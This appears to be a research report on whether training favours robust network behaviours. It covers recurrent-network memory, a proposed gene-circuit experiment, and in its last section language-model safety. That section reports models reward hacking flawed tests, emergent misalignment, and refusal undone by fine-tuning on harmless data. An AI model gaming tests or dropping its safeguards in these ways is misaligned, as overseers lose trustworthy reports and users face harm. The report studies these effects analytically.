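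They also wrote a program that finds a network's fixed points and cycles, and used it to map the parameter values where bifurcations occur. The steep cliffs in the loss closely followed these boundaries. Generalized teacher forcing, a training method that mixes the correct states into the network's own, avoids some types of bifurcation completely.

A network that starts with one attractor can't gain a second without a bifurcation, though, so training that avoided all bifurcations couldn't produce this kind of memory. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) followed the process in a network of 81 neurons that learned six random patterns. Bifurcations created the attractors that stored the memories. They also destroyed such attractors, both during training on one set of patterns and after a switch to another. The network used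 Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, so the experiment shows how memories form and disappear as weights change, but not which memories gradient descent tends to produce.

### Building memories before training

If ordinary training struggles to create attractors, one remedy is to create them beforehand. To count attractors, Lambrechts and colleagues first took states that a network had passed through during a task, gave them all the same constant input, and let the network run for up to thousands of steps. They measured how many attractors the network can reach by dividing the number of distinct endpoints by the number of starting states. With 200 starting states, the score ranges from 1/200, if all of them end at the same point, to 1, if each ends somewhere different.

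Most standard networks started with a single attractor. When the task was to remember five numbers hidden in a noisy sequence, the loss began to fall only when the score began to rise. Among three runs of one network type, only the run whose score rose and stayed high learned the task well.

They then added a warm-up phase of 100 gradient steps that pushed the score towards 0.95 before training on the task began. The clearest test was to repeat the first number in a sequence of 50, 300 or 600 random numbers. The numbers had a variance of 1, so always answering zero would give a loss of 1. After 50 passes through the data, the average loss was above 0.5 for ordinary networks and below 0.001 for warmed-up ones. Cells that Vecoven and colleagues had designed to be bistable also did well at all three lengths, without any warm-up.

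In a maze where the agent had to remember a signal along a corridor of 200 steps, every type of warmed-up network except one variant found the best strategy sooner than the ordinary ones. But warm-up didn't help networks that read shuffled images of digits one pixel at a time, and it made two of the network types worse. A network that stores information only in separate attractors has a limited number of states available, so it loses precision. Warming up half of each layer gave good results on both kinds of task.

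Warm-up also changes the weights in other ways, so we can't credit the entire improvement to attractors. But the experiment shows that good multistable solutions existed and that ordinary training often failed to find them in the time allowed. A behaviour that would be robust once formed can therefore be missing from trained networks because gradients rarely lead to it. Similarly, in evolution, there are phenotypes that mutations almost never produce.

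### Which memories survive changes to the weights?

Besides separate attractors, a network can store information in a continuous attractor, which is a line or ring of resting states. The network's position along it can represent any value in a range. The simplest example is a unit without tanh, $x_{\text{new}} = wx$, with $w$ exactly 1. It holds whatever number we put into it, and a small change in its state stays the same size, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

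But this memory breaks easily. If $w$ falls to 0.99, the stored number shrinks to 37% of its value after 100 steps, and if $w$ rises to 1.01, it grows 2.7-fold. Reducing $w$ by 1% in the bistable unit with $w = 1.5$ lowers its high state only from 0.859 to 0.853, and the stored bit survives indefinitely.

Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, turn this contrast into a general theory and add a third kind of memory, based on oscillation:

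| Memory | Can gradients cross a long delay? | Does it survive small weight changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attractors | No | Yes |
| Continuous attractor | Yes | No |
| Cycle, or several rhythms combined | Yes | Yes |

A cycle stores information in its phase, which is how far around the cycle the network is. If we push the network slightly ahead, it stays ahead by the same amount. A small change in the weights alters the cycle's shape and timing but doesn't destroy it. Park and colleagues conjecture that oscillation is the only mechanism with both advantages, and they use it to set the starting weights of networks for tasks that involve timing.

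If parameter robustness guided training, we would therefore expect networks to avoid continuous attractors whenever an alternative exists. They don't.

### The same solution in forty networks

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on context-dependent integration, in which a network receives two noisy signals and a cue and must keep a running total of the signal the cue selects. They used ten random seeds at each of four scales for the starting weights. All 40 networks found the same solution, which has two lines of nearly resting states, one for each cue. The activity moves along these lines as the total changes.

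To find out whether other solutions existed, they trained a new network with an extra penalty:

$$L' = L + \lambda S$$

Here $S$ measures how well a linear formula can predict the first network's activity from the new network's activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before computing $S$, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, since two networks that solve the same task must share it. The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty had measured how well the first network predicts the new one, the new network could have lowered it by running the usual solution in some neurons and adding unrelated activity in others.

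The penalised network solved the task with oscillations instead of lines. A third network, penalised for resembling either of the first two, solved it another way. The method also worked on two other tasks.

One task was a three-bit memory, in which each of three outputs must show whether the last pulse on its channel was up or down. Ordinary networks used eight attractors, one for each combination, arranged like the corners of a cube. The first penalised network had no stable fixed points at any of the eight output states, and the second had only unstable fixed points at the corners. Both held the three bits in activity that kept changing, and their outputs were slightly imperfect. In the other task, which was to remember an angle, ordinary networks used a ring of resting states, while the first penalised network kept the angle in a rotating pattern.

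Ordinary networks were usually more accurate under the conditions they had trained on, so part of their advantage may be a lower loss. But the usual solution is not always the most robust to noisy input. One alternative did better than the ordinary networks at integration when the input was very noisy, and another did better at remembering angles when both the noise and the memory demand were high.

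These results also only partly match the predictions from parameter robustness. The eight attractors survive small weight changes as a form of memory, while exact lines and rings don't. In practice, trained networks have approximate lines that need to hold a value only for the length of a trial, so a small weight change would cause slow drift rather than immediate failure. But oscillating alternatives existed for all three tasks, and ordinary training didn't produce them.

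We can't tell from this experiment how rare the alternatives are. Forty networks reached the same solution, which shows that training finds it very reliably, but the penalty produced only a couple of alternatives per task. Without a reference ensemble of networks with equal loss, we don't know whether the usual solution also has the largest volume.

### The pull towards small weights

A simpler task let Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, work out which solution gradient descent prefers. The network receives one brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay $\tau$. The neurons are linear, so the state follows

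$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + v\,u(t), \qquad y = c^\top x$$

where $u$ is the input, $y$ the output, and $v$ and $c$ the input and output weights. Time is in units of a neuron's own decay time.

If all the weights start small, training lines them up along a single direction $r$. The recurrent weights become $W = k\,rr^\top$, and the input and output weights both become $p\,r$. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that the whole network acts like a single neuron with feedback $k$. The output at the end of the delay is $p^2e^{(k-1)\tau}$, and the two strengths grow together:

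$$k = \frac{\tau}{2}\,p^2$$

Training stops when the output is correct. For a delay of 1, this happens at $k = 0.69$, so the memory is already fading when the network reads it out. For a delay of 2, $k$ is exactly 1 and the memory holds steady. For a delay of 10, $k$ reaches 1.15 and the activity grows. The output is right at time 10 but 4.4 times too large at time 20, and the loss doesn't measure the later error.

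Qian and Pehlevan show that if we cap $k$ at 1, training on delays longer than 2 approaches the stable solution with the smallest weights. Without the cap, these delays produce the same simple structure but an unstable memory. For these delays, the preference for small weights therefore depends on the cap, at least in linear networks.

#### Less activity, more noise

Networks can economise on activity as well as on weight size. Real neurons use energy when they are active, so Qian and Pehlevan looked for networks that solve the task with as little total activity as possible. The best ones keep the pulse faint, pass it along a chain of neurons and amplify it just in time for the output. With 100 neurons and a delay of 10, such a chain can have a total activity as low as about 0.31, while a memory that holds a steady value of 1 has a total of at least 10.

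The price is sensitivity to noise. Let $\tilde x(t)$ be the activity that a pulse of size 1 produces, and let $\tilde q(t)$ be how strongly the final output depends on each neuron's activity at time $t$. The output has to be correct, so $\tilde q(t)^\top \tilde x(t) = 1$ throughout the delay. If the activity is ten times fainter, the output must depend on it at least ten times as strongly. Adding this up over time gives

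$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

where $E_x$ is total activity and $E_q$ measures how much random noise in the neurons disturbs the output. For a delay of 10, a network with $E_x = 5$ must have an $E_q$ of at least 20.

The same conflict appeared in networks with tanh neurons trained to remember one of two stimuli. A strong penalty on weights produced low-rank networks with separate stable attractors, much like the usual solutions to memory tasks. As the penalty on activity increased relative to the penalty on weights, a brief, precisely timed pattern replaced the attractors. Those networks were more sensitive to noise. In these experiments, small weights therefore tended to accompany state robustness, and a preference for one could easily be mistaken for a preference for the other.

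### When the learning rate decides

On timing tasks, the step size can determine which memory a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to stay silent for a set delay and then respond, and found two mechanisms. In one, the activity almost stops as it passes a line of slow points, then settles at an attractor. In the other, it travels around a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby activity, and the network responds at a certain point on the loop. Both work equally well during the trial, but afterwards the first network stays at its attractor while the second repeats the sequence.

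For a given delay, low learning rates tended to produce slow points and higher ones produced cycles. Above a critical learning rate, networks learned nothing useful. In one run, a network learned slow points, which then bent into a curve and finally became a cycle. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a mixture of the two, in which activity slowed as it passed slow points but ended in a limit cycle.

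Kurtkaya and colleagues calculated how the critical learning rate depends on the delay $T$ in simple models of each mechanism. For slow points, this rate falls as $T^{-4}$ to $T^{-5}$, so doubling the delay divides it by 16 to 32. For cycles, it falls as $T^{-2}$ to $T^{-3}$, so doubling the delay divides it by 4 to 8.

Parameter sensitivity helps to explain the difference. In the model of a slow point, $dx/dt = x^2 + r$, the state takes about $\pi/\sqrt{r}$ to pass the slow point. In the model of a cycle, the delay is half a period, or $1/(2r)$, where $r$ is now the frequency. If we allow a 10% error in the delay $T$, $r$ can change by about $2/T^2$ in the first model and $0.05/T$ in the second. The two versions of $r$ have different units, so we can't compare these tolerances directly. But slow points lose robustness faster as the delay grows, because doubling the delay cuts their tolerance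 fourfold, compared with twofold for cycles.

They then trained more than 35,000 networks to remember one of two cues and respond on the matching side. The critical learning rate fell with the delay $T$ as $T^{-2.4}$, or about fivefold for each doubling, and longer delays favoured cycles, as predicted. A small change to the task, requiring the networks to fall silent after responding, had an even larger effect. Nearly all the networks that succeeded then learned cycles, and the critical rate fell only as $T^{-1.57}$.

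Here training does seem to reject solutions that are too sensitive to their parameters, and it rejects more of them when the steps are larger. The mechanism resembles the limit on curvature described earlier. It does not require comparing robust and fragile networks of equal loss, and the sensitive solution remains if the learning rate is low enough.

### How much do solutions vary?

Other experiments found far more variety than the 40 integration networks showed. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the behaviour, activity and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. It reports that networks with similar performance can work in very different ways.

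Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with identical settings and found qualitatively different solutions. The networks gave identical outputs during training, but their internal dynamics fell into a few classes. The networks' activity on familiar inputs partly predicted their class.

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms on command. Some switched by activating different neurons, some by shifting the average activity level, and some by changing which neurons oscillated in step. Most networks combined these methods, and the method responsible for a particular switch varied from run to run. But in all 20 networks, the slowest rhythm had its own group of neurons.

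Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of task. Qian and Pehlevan chose tasks whose usual solutions rely on attractors, and they note that solutions to timing tasks are already more varied. The loss for rhythm switching measured only the share of power in the right frequency band, so it did not constrain the internal mechanism. A bias in training would be easiest to detect on a task like this, where several mechanisms succeed, because the proportion of networks using each one could change with the step size or the noise.

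### Small weights, robust weights or easy learning?

Small weights and parameter robustness are different properties, and the pulse task shows that they can favour different memories. Suppose we add an independent random change with standard deviation $s$ to every recurrent weight. To first order, a change $\delta W$ alters the output by

$$\delta y = \int_0^\tau \tilde q(t)^\top\,\delta W\,\tilde x(t)\,dt$$

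We can apply this to three memories that all give the correct output after a delay of 10. The first holds a steady value, the second rotates through half a turn in a plane, and the third is a chain of two neurons with a forward connection of strength 10.

| Memory | Sum of squared recurrent weights | Typical output error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | $10s$ |
| Rotating | 2.2 | $7.1s$ |
| Two-neuron chain | 101 | $167s$ |

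The steady memory has the smallest weights, but the rotating one is less sensitive to random weight changes because it spreads the signal over two directions, and the errors in the two partly average out. The chain is by far the most fragile, and nearly all of its fragility comes from a stray connection from its second neuron back to its first.

The ranking of the steady and rotating memories depends on how we measure weight changes. If the noise is proportional to the overall size of the recurrent weights, the rotating memory loses its advantage because its weights are larger, and its error is about 5% larger than the steady memory's. Under that measure, training could favour the steady memory for either reason.

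The evidence for small weights is still stronger, because we can calculate step by step how gradient descent approaches the rank-one solution, without invoking noise or competition between networks. But the calculation assumes small starting weights, and some of the 40 integration networks started with large ones. Training may have added a small, simple change to those weights, or the usual solution may be the easiest to reach. The experiments with warm-up and learning rates show that how easily training reaches a solution can by itself determine whether a network learns it, at least when the delay is long.

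None of the experiments here that compare rival mechanisms changed each mechanism's weights by the same amount to see which failed first. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) examines damage to trained networks on timing and decision tasks, but to detect a bias towards parameter robustness, researchers would need to compare solutions with equal loss and control for the size of their weights. Otherwise, robust memories might be more common than fragile ones only because they have smaller weights or because gradients seldom lead to the fragile ones.

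## What experiment would test the prediction directly?

The most direct test would be to train many copies of a small network on Kikuchi's switching task and compare them with randomly drawn networks that perform equally well. If training favours robust behaviours, fragile one-way switches should be rarer among the trained networks. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although Kikuchi suggested using a similar method on neural networks. The closest work uses gradient descent to train models of gene circuits.

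### Gene circuits trained by gradient descent

In *Adapting machine-learning algorithms to design gene circuits*, Hiscock (2019) trained small circuits for several tasks, including a switch whose output should be 0 below a certain input and 1 above it. Training produced a steep response, but every simulation started from the same low gene activity. The loss therefore didn't distinguish a steep monostable response from a toggle or a one-way switch, and Hiscock doesn't report lowering the input again to check which one had formed. Another circuit had to turn on permanently after a long enough pulse, and training produced one that did so through positive feedback. So gradient descent can build a one-way switch when the loss requires one, but how often it does so otherwise is still unknown. Hiscock also ran evolution and random search on a third task, but compared only their speed.

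The closest thing to a reference ensemble is in *Finding gene network topologies for given biological function with recurrent neural network* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Shen and colleagues studied a two-gene circuit that had to oscillate in response to one signal and stay on in response to another. They trained a network 200 times and worked out which gene regulated which in each result. Separately, they tested 2,304 possible wirings, each with 160,000 random parameter settings, and found 104 that worked. Training produced 64 different wirings. Only 21 of these were among the 104, but they accounted for 38% of the training runs.

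Most of the matching wirings shared one core, in which the first gene activates itself and the second gene, and the second represses the first. Training rarely found another large family of working circuits until Shen and colleagues fixed the second gene's starting level and split the training into two stages. They suspect that weights starting near zero lead repeated runs to the same solution. The preference for this core may reflect limited reachability or robustness, because the core was already known to be the most robust two-gene oscillator. Shen and colleagues measure a wiring's robustness by how many random parameter settings work, which this report calls volume. Their result therefore can't separate reachability from volume. The trained networks also followed different equations from the enumerated circuits.

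Gradient descent doesn't remove all fragile solutions. In *From the possible to the optimal*, Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues (2026) trained gene networks to divide a simulated embryo into regions that keep their proportions when its length varies. They took the 107 four-gene networks that succeeded fully and removed genes or groups of connections without retraining. The altered networks ranged from keeping the proportions to losing them. Fragile networks appeared even though training had included fresh noise in gene activity at every step to encourage robust solutions. Without a reference ensemble, we can't tell whether fragile networks were rarer than they would have been by chance.

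Other studies show that the tools for this experiment exist. *Evolving Differentiable Gene Regulatory Networks* (Wilson, Harrington and colleagues, 2018) combined evolution and gradient descent on the same gene networks. In *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), a gradient-trained gene network classified 97.8% of new handwritten digits correctly. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) trained a network on simulations of a genetic toggle switch from 81 starting states. But its training data already contained the bistability, so the result doesn't show which behaviours training favours.

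### The network and the task

Gradient descent needs weights that it can change gradually. One option is a network of ten genes in which every gene can regulate all ten, including itself, and each of the 100 weights can take any value between −1 and 1. If we draw the weights uniformly from this range, the variances of the ten weights acting on each gene add up to 10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3, close to the 3 in Kikuchi's networks. The limit of 1 prevents any gene from becoming a switch by itself, which it could do if its weight on itself were above 2.

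The loss is 1 minus the rise in output when the input goes from low to high, and we compare networks only when their loss is between 0.09 and 0.10. Minibatches need trials that differ, so each of 100 trials could use a slightly different low input (0 to 0.1) and high input (1 to 1.1). A switch that turns on just below 1 would still work in every trial.

The reference ensemble samples evenly from all weight settings in the allowed range that have this loss. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) similarly estimated how much of the parameter space has each value of the loss, for continuous networks with nine to 73 parameters. Simple random sampling was enough for them, and a combination of Wang–Landau and multicanonical sampling confirmed the result. Good switches are probably too rare for simple sampling, so this experiment would need the combined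 method from the start. *Rational design of complex phenotype via network models* (2020) could serve as a check on still smaller circuits, since it examines which three-gene networks act as bistable switches over the widest range of parameters.

A pilot run should check that all three responses occur in the reference ensemble at this loss, and that the ensemble includes both robust and fragile one-way switches. If either check fails, the task needs a different loss band or more genes.

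### Five ways to train

- **Full-batch descent** computes each gradient from all 100 trials.
- **Minibatch descent** uses ten trials at a time.
- **Descent with weight noise** perturbs the weights before computing each gradient.
- **Evolution strategies** uses 100 noisy copies per round.
- **A mutating population** of 1,000 networks follows Kikuchi's steady-state rule.

The noise and the mutations should have the same sizes, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per weight. An extra run using the mutation procedure of Whitelam and colleagues would be useful. Without second-order selection, its long-run results should match the reference ensemble, so a mismatch would suggest a sampling fault.

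About 1,000 separate runs per setting would be enough to detect a modest effect. If 20% of the reference ensemble are fragile one-way switches, the standard error for 1,000 trained networks is 1.3 percentage points, so a fall to 15% would be clearly detectable. Evolved networks from the same population share ancestors and don't count as separate runs, so the evolution arm needs many populations.

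### Measuring fragility in two ways

Kikuchi's input sweep can classify every network as monostable, a toggle switch or a one-way switch. The one-way switches then need to be divided by fragility, because Kaneko and Kikuchi found that the robustness of sampled bistable networks varied widely at every level of fitness.

The first measure is the number of essential connections, found by setting each weight to zero in turn. The second is the largest amount of random noise we can add to all the weights in copies of the network with half the copies still working. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) used a similar test, measuring the share of performance a network kept, averaged over 50 perturbations. We should also run each perturbed copy through the input sweep, because a damaged network can lose its fitness and keep its memory, or the reverse.

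The two measures can disagree. Suppose a gene needs a total activating weight of 1 from other genes that are all equally active:

| | One connection of strength 1 | Nine connections of strength 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight lost by cutting one connection | 100% | 11% |
| Typical change in the total from noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.11 |

Spreading the job over nine connections protects against cuts but makes the total three times as sensitive to noise. It also makes the weights much smaller, so a preference for small weights could look like a preference for robustness if we only counted essential connections.

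### What each explanation predicts

Volume sampling predicts the same mix of behaviours as in the reference ensemble, and a robustness bias predicts fewer fragile switches. A small-weight bias would work against all one-way switches that need strong feedback, and limited reachability would leave out whatever the search seldom gets to. For one-way switches, compared with the reference ensemble, the predictions are:

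| Training method | Volume sampling | Robustness bias | Small-weight bias | Limited reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch descent | No difference | Fewer fragile ones, but only with long steps | Fewer overall, and more of them built from many weak connections | Depends on the starting weights |
| Minibatch descent | No difference | Fewer fragile ones as batches shrink | Same as full-batch | Same as full-batch |
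| Descent with weight noise | No difference | Fewer fragile ones as noise grows | Same as full-batch | May change once noise smooths the loss |
| Evolution strategies | No difference | Fewer fragile ones as noise grows | Weaker, because the weights drift | May change once noise smooths the loss |
| Mutating population | Fewer fragile ones | Fewer fragile ones | Fewer fragile ones | Fewer fragile ones |

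The bottom row is the same under all four explanations because they concern training, while second-order selection should act on a large population regardless. If fragile switches were not rarer in that population, the change to continuous weights would have removed Kikuchi's effect, and we could learn little from the other rows about whether training shares it.

A shortage that grows with the noise isn't enough to show a robustness bias, because noise also changes which solutions a search can find. In a test with long simulations, *Evolutionary algorithms as an alternative to backpropagation for supervised training* (2023) found that direct gradients were sometimes far too large or had the wrong sign. Evolution strategies followed the general trend, because averaging over noisy copies smooths the loss. Near a switching point, this smoothing could help training find switches that direct gradients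 miss.

#### Starting with finished switches

We can remove reachability from the comparison by starting each method from networks that already work. We would take 500 robust and 500 fragile one-way switches from the reference ensemble, count every loss below 0.10 as exactly 0.10, and continue training. Full-batch descent then has no slope to follow, so it stays where it is. With weight noise, some copies of a fragile switch fall outside the working region and score worse, which can push the original towards the interior. If fragile switches disappear under noise and robust ones don't, limited reachability can't explain the difference, and neither can a pull towards small weights, as long as the loss has no penalty on weight size.

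The input sweep should then show what the fragile switches turned into. If most became robust one-way switches, training favours robust versions of a behaviour but doesn't exclude the behaviour itself. If they became toggles or monostable networks, the result would be much closer to Kikuchi's phenotype selection.

### Confounds

Hiscock drew starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, so they were much smaller than typical weights in the reference ensemble proposed here, which are distributed evenly between −1 and 1. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* concludes that solutions are isolated in parameter space, so the starting point largely determines which one training finds. Each method should therefore be tested with starting weights at several scales, including the reference ensemble's distribution. A shortage that appears only with small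 starting weights would count against a general robustness bias.

**Weight size.** Kikuchi's response curve rules out exact rescaling, but noise of a fixed size still affects a network less if its weights are larger. Experimenters should therefore report tolerated noise both in absolute terms and relative to the network's average weight, and compare trained and reference networks with weights of similar size. They should also omit weight penalties or match them across methods. Tkachenko and colleagues note that the penalty in their gradient descent plays a similar role to the drift setting in their evolutionary method, so using a penalty in only one method would make the comparison unfair.

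The labels "reversible" and "irreversible" depend on the input range, as they did for Kikuchi's networks. Sweeping the input to every network from −10 to 10 as well, and recording where each network turns on and off, would show whether training changes the memory itself or only moves the switching points.

**Stopping time.** A network can change its behaviour after it has solved the task, as the single self-exciting unit did when it drifted from toggle to one-way switch. Yang, Arora and Bachmann saw similar drift in their nine-parameter network, whose weights kept changing long after its loss fell sharply at about 70,000 passes through the data. Each run should save the network when it first enters the loss band, then again after, say, twice and ten times as many steps with the loss capped at 0.10.

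The main experiment must leave out trials that test switching off, in which the input falls again and the output must follow. Including them would let ordinary selection remove one-way switches. A second version should include these trials to measure how strong that selection is. *Neuromorphic computing with optomechanical oscillators* (2026) describes a related method, which averages the gradient over many starting states so that each input leads to one output. This method would penalise one-way switches but not toggles if it were applied only at inputs of 0 and 1. It would penalise toggles too at intermediate inputs.

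### How much computing would it take?

The ten-gene experiment needs little computing time. If a network needs 200 updates to settle at each of two inputs, testing it on 100 trials takes 100 × 400 × 100 = 4 million multiplications. Kikuchi's sampling budget of 12 billion proposed changes would then take about 13 hours at a trillion multiplications per second, well below the peak speed of a modern graphics processor (GPU). The mutating populations would take longer, about 56 hours for each mutation size, if a hundred populations each ran for a million generations with 500 new networks per generation. These estimates assume that the program handles many networks at once, because the updates for any one network must run in sequence.

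For larger networks, the best guide is Pakman and colleagues' sampling of binary networks. They divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a random walk for each window on a separate GPU, and allowed neighbouring walks to swap networks. With 300 or 600 training images, sampling networks of 75,958 to 151,862 weights took between 274 and 645 hours on four or six GPUs, or roughly 1,100 to 3,900 GPU-hours per network and dataset. Each walk ran at about 1.5 million steps per hour.

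A network of 276 genes with all possible connections has 76,176 weights. Testing one candidate would take about 3 billion multiplications, 2.5 times as many as Pakman and colleagues needed to run their base model on all its images. With 390 genes, or about 152,000 weights, it would take about 3 times as many as they needed. If the number of steps stayed the same, one reference ensemble would take between one and three months on similar hardware.

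This could be too low, because their walks covered only the six highest training accuracies and a window of test accuracy about ten percentage points wide. A walk that regularly returns to poor networks, as Kikuchi's did, has to cover a much wider range of accuracies. Changing continuous weights may also require smaller steps than flipping signs does. It would make sense to run the ten-gene version first and add genes only if fragile switches turn out to be rarer after training than in the reference ensemble.

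## Would a bias toward robust behaviours keep hazardous ones out?

Probably not reliably, at least in current language models. Even if training favours robust behaviours, it would exclude hazardous ones only if all of these premises hold:

1. Hazardous behaviours are more fragile in weight space than harmless ones with the same training score.
2. Hazardous behaviours don't earn a higher score.
3. The bias is strong enough to matter over the length of real training.
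4. Further training doesn't replace a fragile version of a hazardous behaviour with a robust one.

The evidence is clearest against the premise about scores, because training often rewards cheating. The other premises are harder to judge, because researchers ran most of the relevant experiments for different reasons.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether hazardous behaviours are fragile. It occurs when researchers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller dataset) on harmful examples from one subject, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident while fine-tuning a model on insecure code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

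The model can fit the examples in at least two ways. The narrow solution is to give bad answers only on the subject of the examples, and the broad one is to give harmful answers to all sorts of questions. If hazardous behaviours were more fragile, the broad solution should be easier to break than the narrow one.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions by efficiency (how little the model has to change to fit the examples) and stability (how well the fit survives disturbances). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad solution was much easier to reach on these measures. If this holds in general, the worse behaviour is also the more robust one, so a bias toward robustness would favour it.

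Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects than the other. The largest such difference shrank as they scored more answers, so it was probably sampling noise. But they didn't measure how much disturbance each solution could tolerate, and all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

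Training can reach a narrower solution if researchers block the broad one, but it usually ends at the broad one. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weights that contribute to broad misalignment after fine-tuning on one subject. When they set these weights to zero in the original model and then fine-tuned it, the model still learned the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. In most cases this also worked when they fine-tuned on a different subject from the one used to find the weights. Removing random weights had no such effect.

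One possible reason is that the broad solution needs a simpler change to the model. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests this idea with adapters, small add-ons that engineers train instead of the model's own weights. An adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. As rank increased, misalignment started low, peaked at ranks around 50 and then fell. We would expect this if low-rank adapters learn little and high-rank ones have room to learn an exception for a single subject. However, only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions.

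Li and colleagues dispute that there is a single broad behaviour. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The further a question was from the training examples, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (using the best layer for each). Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

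They also removed a pattern of activity linked to misalignment. When they used the pattern from a model trained on insecure code, removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse. Breadth therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and the behaviour's structure may differ between datasets. Soligo and colleagues' comparison may not hold for every kind of harmful training.

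### Good behaviour can be fragile too

A bias toward robustness would act against any fragile behaviour, including desirable ones. Safety training teaches most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal tolerates random weight changes fairly well. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" around the weights of Llama 2's chat model, within which the model stayed equally safe. Larger models had wider basins.

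Chen and colleagues tested how often random changes to a model's weights leave refusal intact. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions do so at a noise size of 0.01. The safety basin, the range of weight changes that leave refusal intact, was considerably smaller in a Mistral model.

Fine-tuning is much more damaging than random noise. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models extra safety training until they refused every harmful request in a test, then fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. Afterwards, one version of the Qwen model complied with 72.4% of the harmful requests, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%. A version of the Llama model complied with 85.7%, but its general-knowledge score fell much further, from 66.5%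 to 52.5%.

Local flatness can be misleading, because a behaviour can start in a flat region and lose that protection as the weights move. Guo and colleagues also estimated how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. Safety training made refusal roughly 100 times less sensitive to these changes in most layers, yet fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to undo it. During the fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusal in part of the last layer rose 11-fold, while that of answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold.

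*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a similar explanation. The first steps of fine-tuning on an unrelated task may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss can bend later steps toward them.

Fine-tuning easily suppressed refusal, but the models retained the ability to refuse, and the behaviour was easy to restore. When Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, they restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. Training on ten safety examples also brought harmful compliance back to zero.

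The amount of training data behind a behaviour may matter more than whether the behaviour is good or bad. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory in which each training dataset pulls a model toward the behaviour it taught, with a force proportional to the dataset's size. Models see far more text in pretraining, their initial training on general text, than in safety training, so further training would tend to move them back toward their pretrained behaviour.

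Some harmful abilities are also easy to break with well-aimed changes. Orgad and colleagues estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers and to ordinary tasks, then zeroed the weights that mattered only for harmful answers. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The model then complied with harmful requests much less often, even when they used tricks that normally get around refusal. It kept most of its other abilities and could still recognise and explain harmful requests.

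By comparison, earlier work cited in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* destroyed safety by removing 3% of the weights, also carefully chosen. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods. The harmful ability is fragile to targeted pruning but not to weight changes in general. Removing a random set of weights of similar size didn't reproduce Orgad and colleagues' result, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability.

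*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists less targeted changes that can also weaken safety, including random noise and quantisation. So it is not a general rule that harmful behaviours are fragile and harmless ones robust. Robustness depends on the behaviour, the model and the kind of change.

### When cheating scores higher

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing the task as intended. If training rewards the hack, ordinary selection favours it, and a preference for the more robust of equally scoring behaviours has little effect.

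In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming problems using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its attempts earn. The tests that checked the solutions had known flaws. When the prompt described these flaws and asked the models not to exploit them, all four still learned to exploit them under most training settings.

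A hack's advantage in reward can outweigh even an extreme disadvantage in robustness. The researchers chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Suppose an honest approach passes 5% of the time and a working hack always passes. If random weight changes broke the hack nine times out of ten and never affected the honest approach, the hack would still pass 10% of the time, twice as often as the honest approach.

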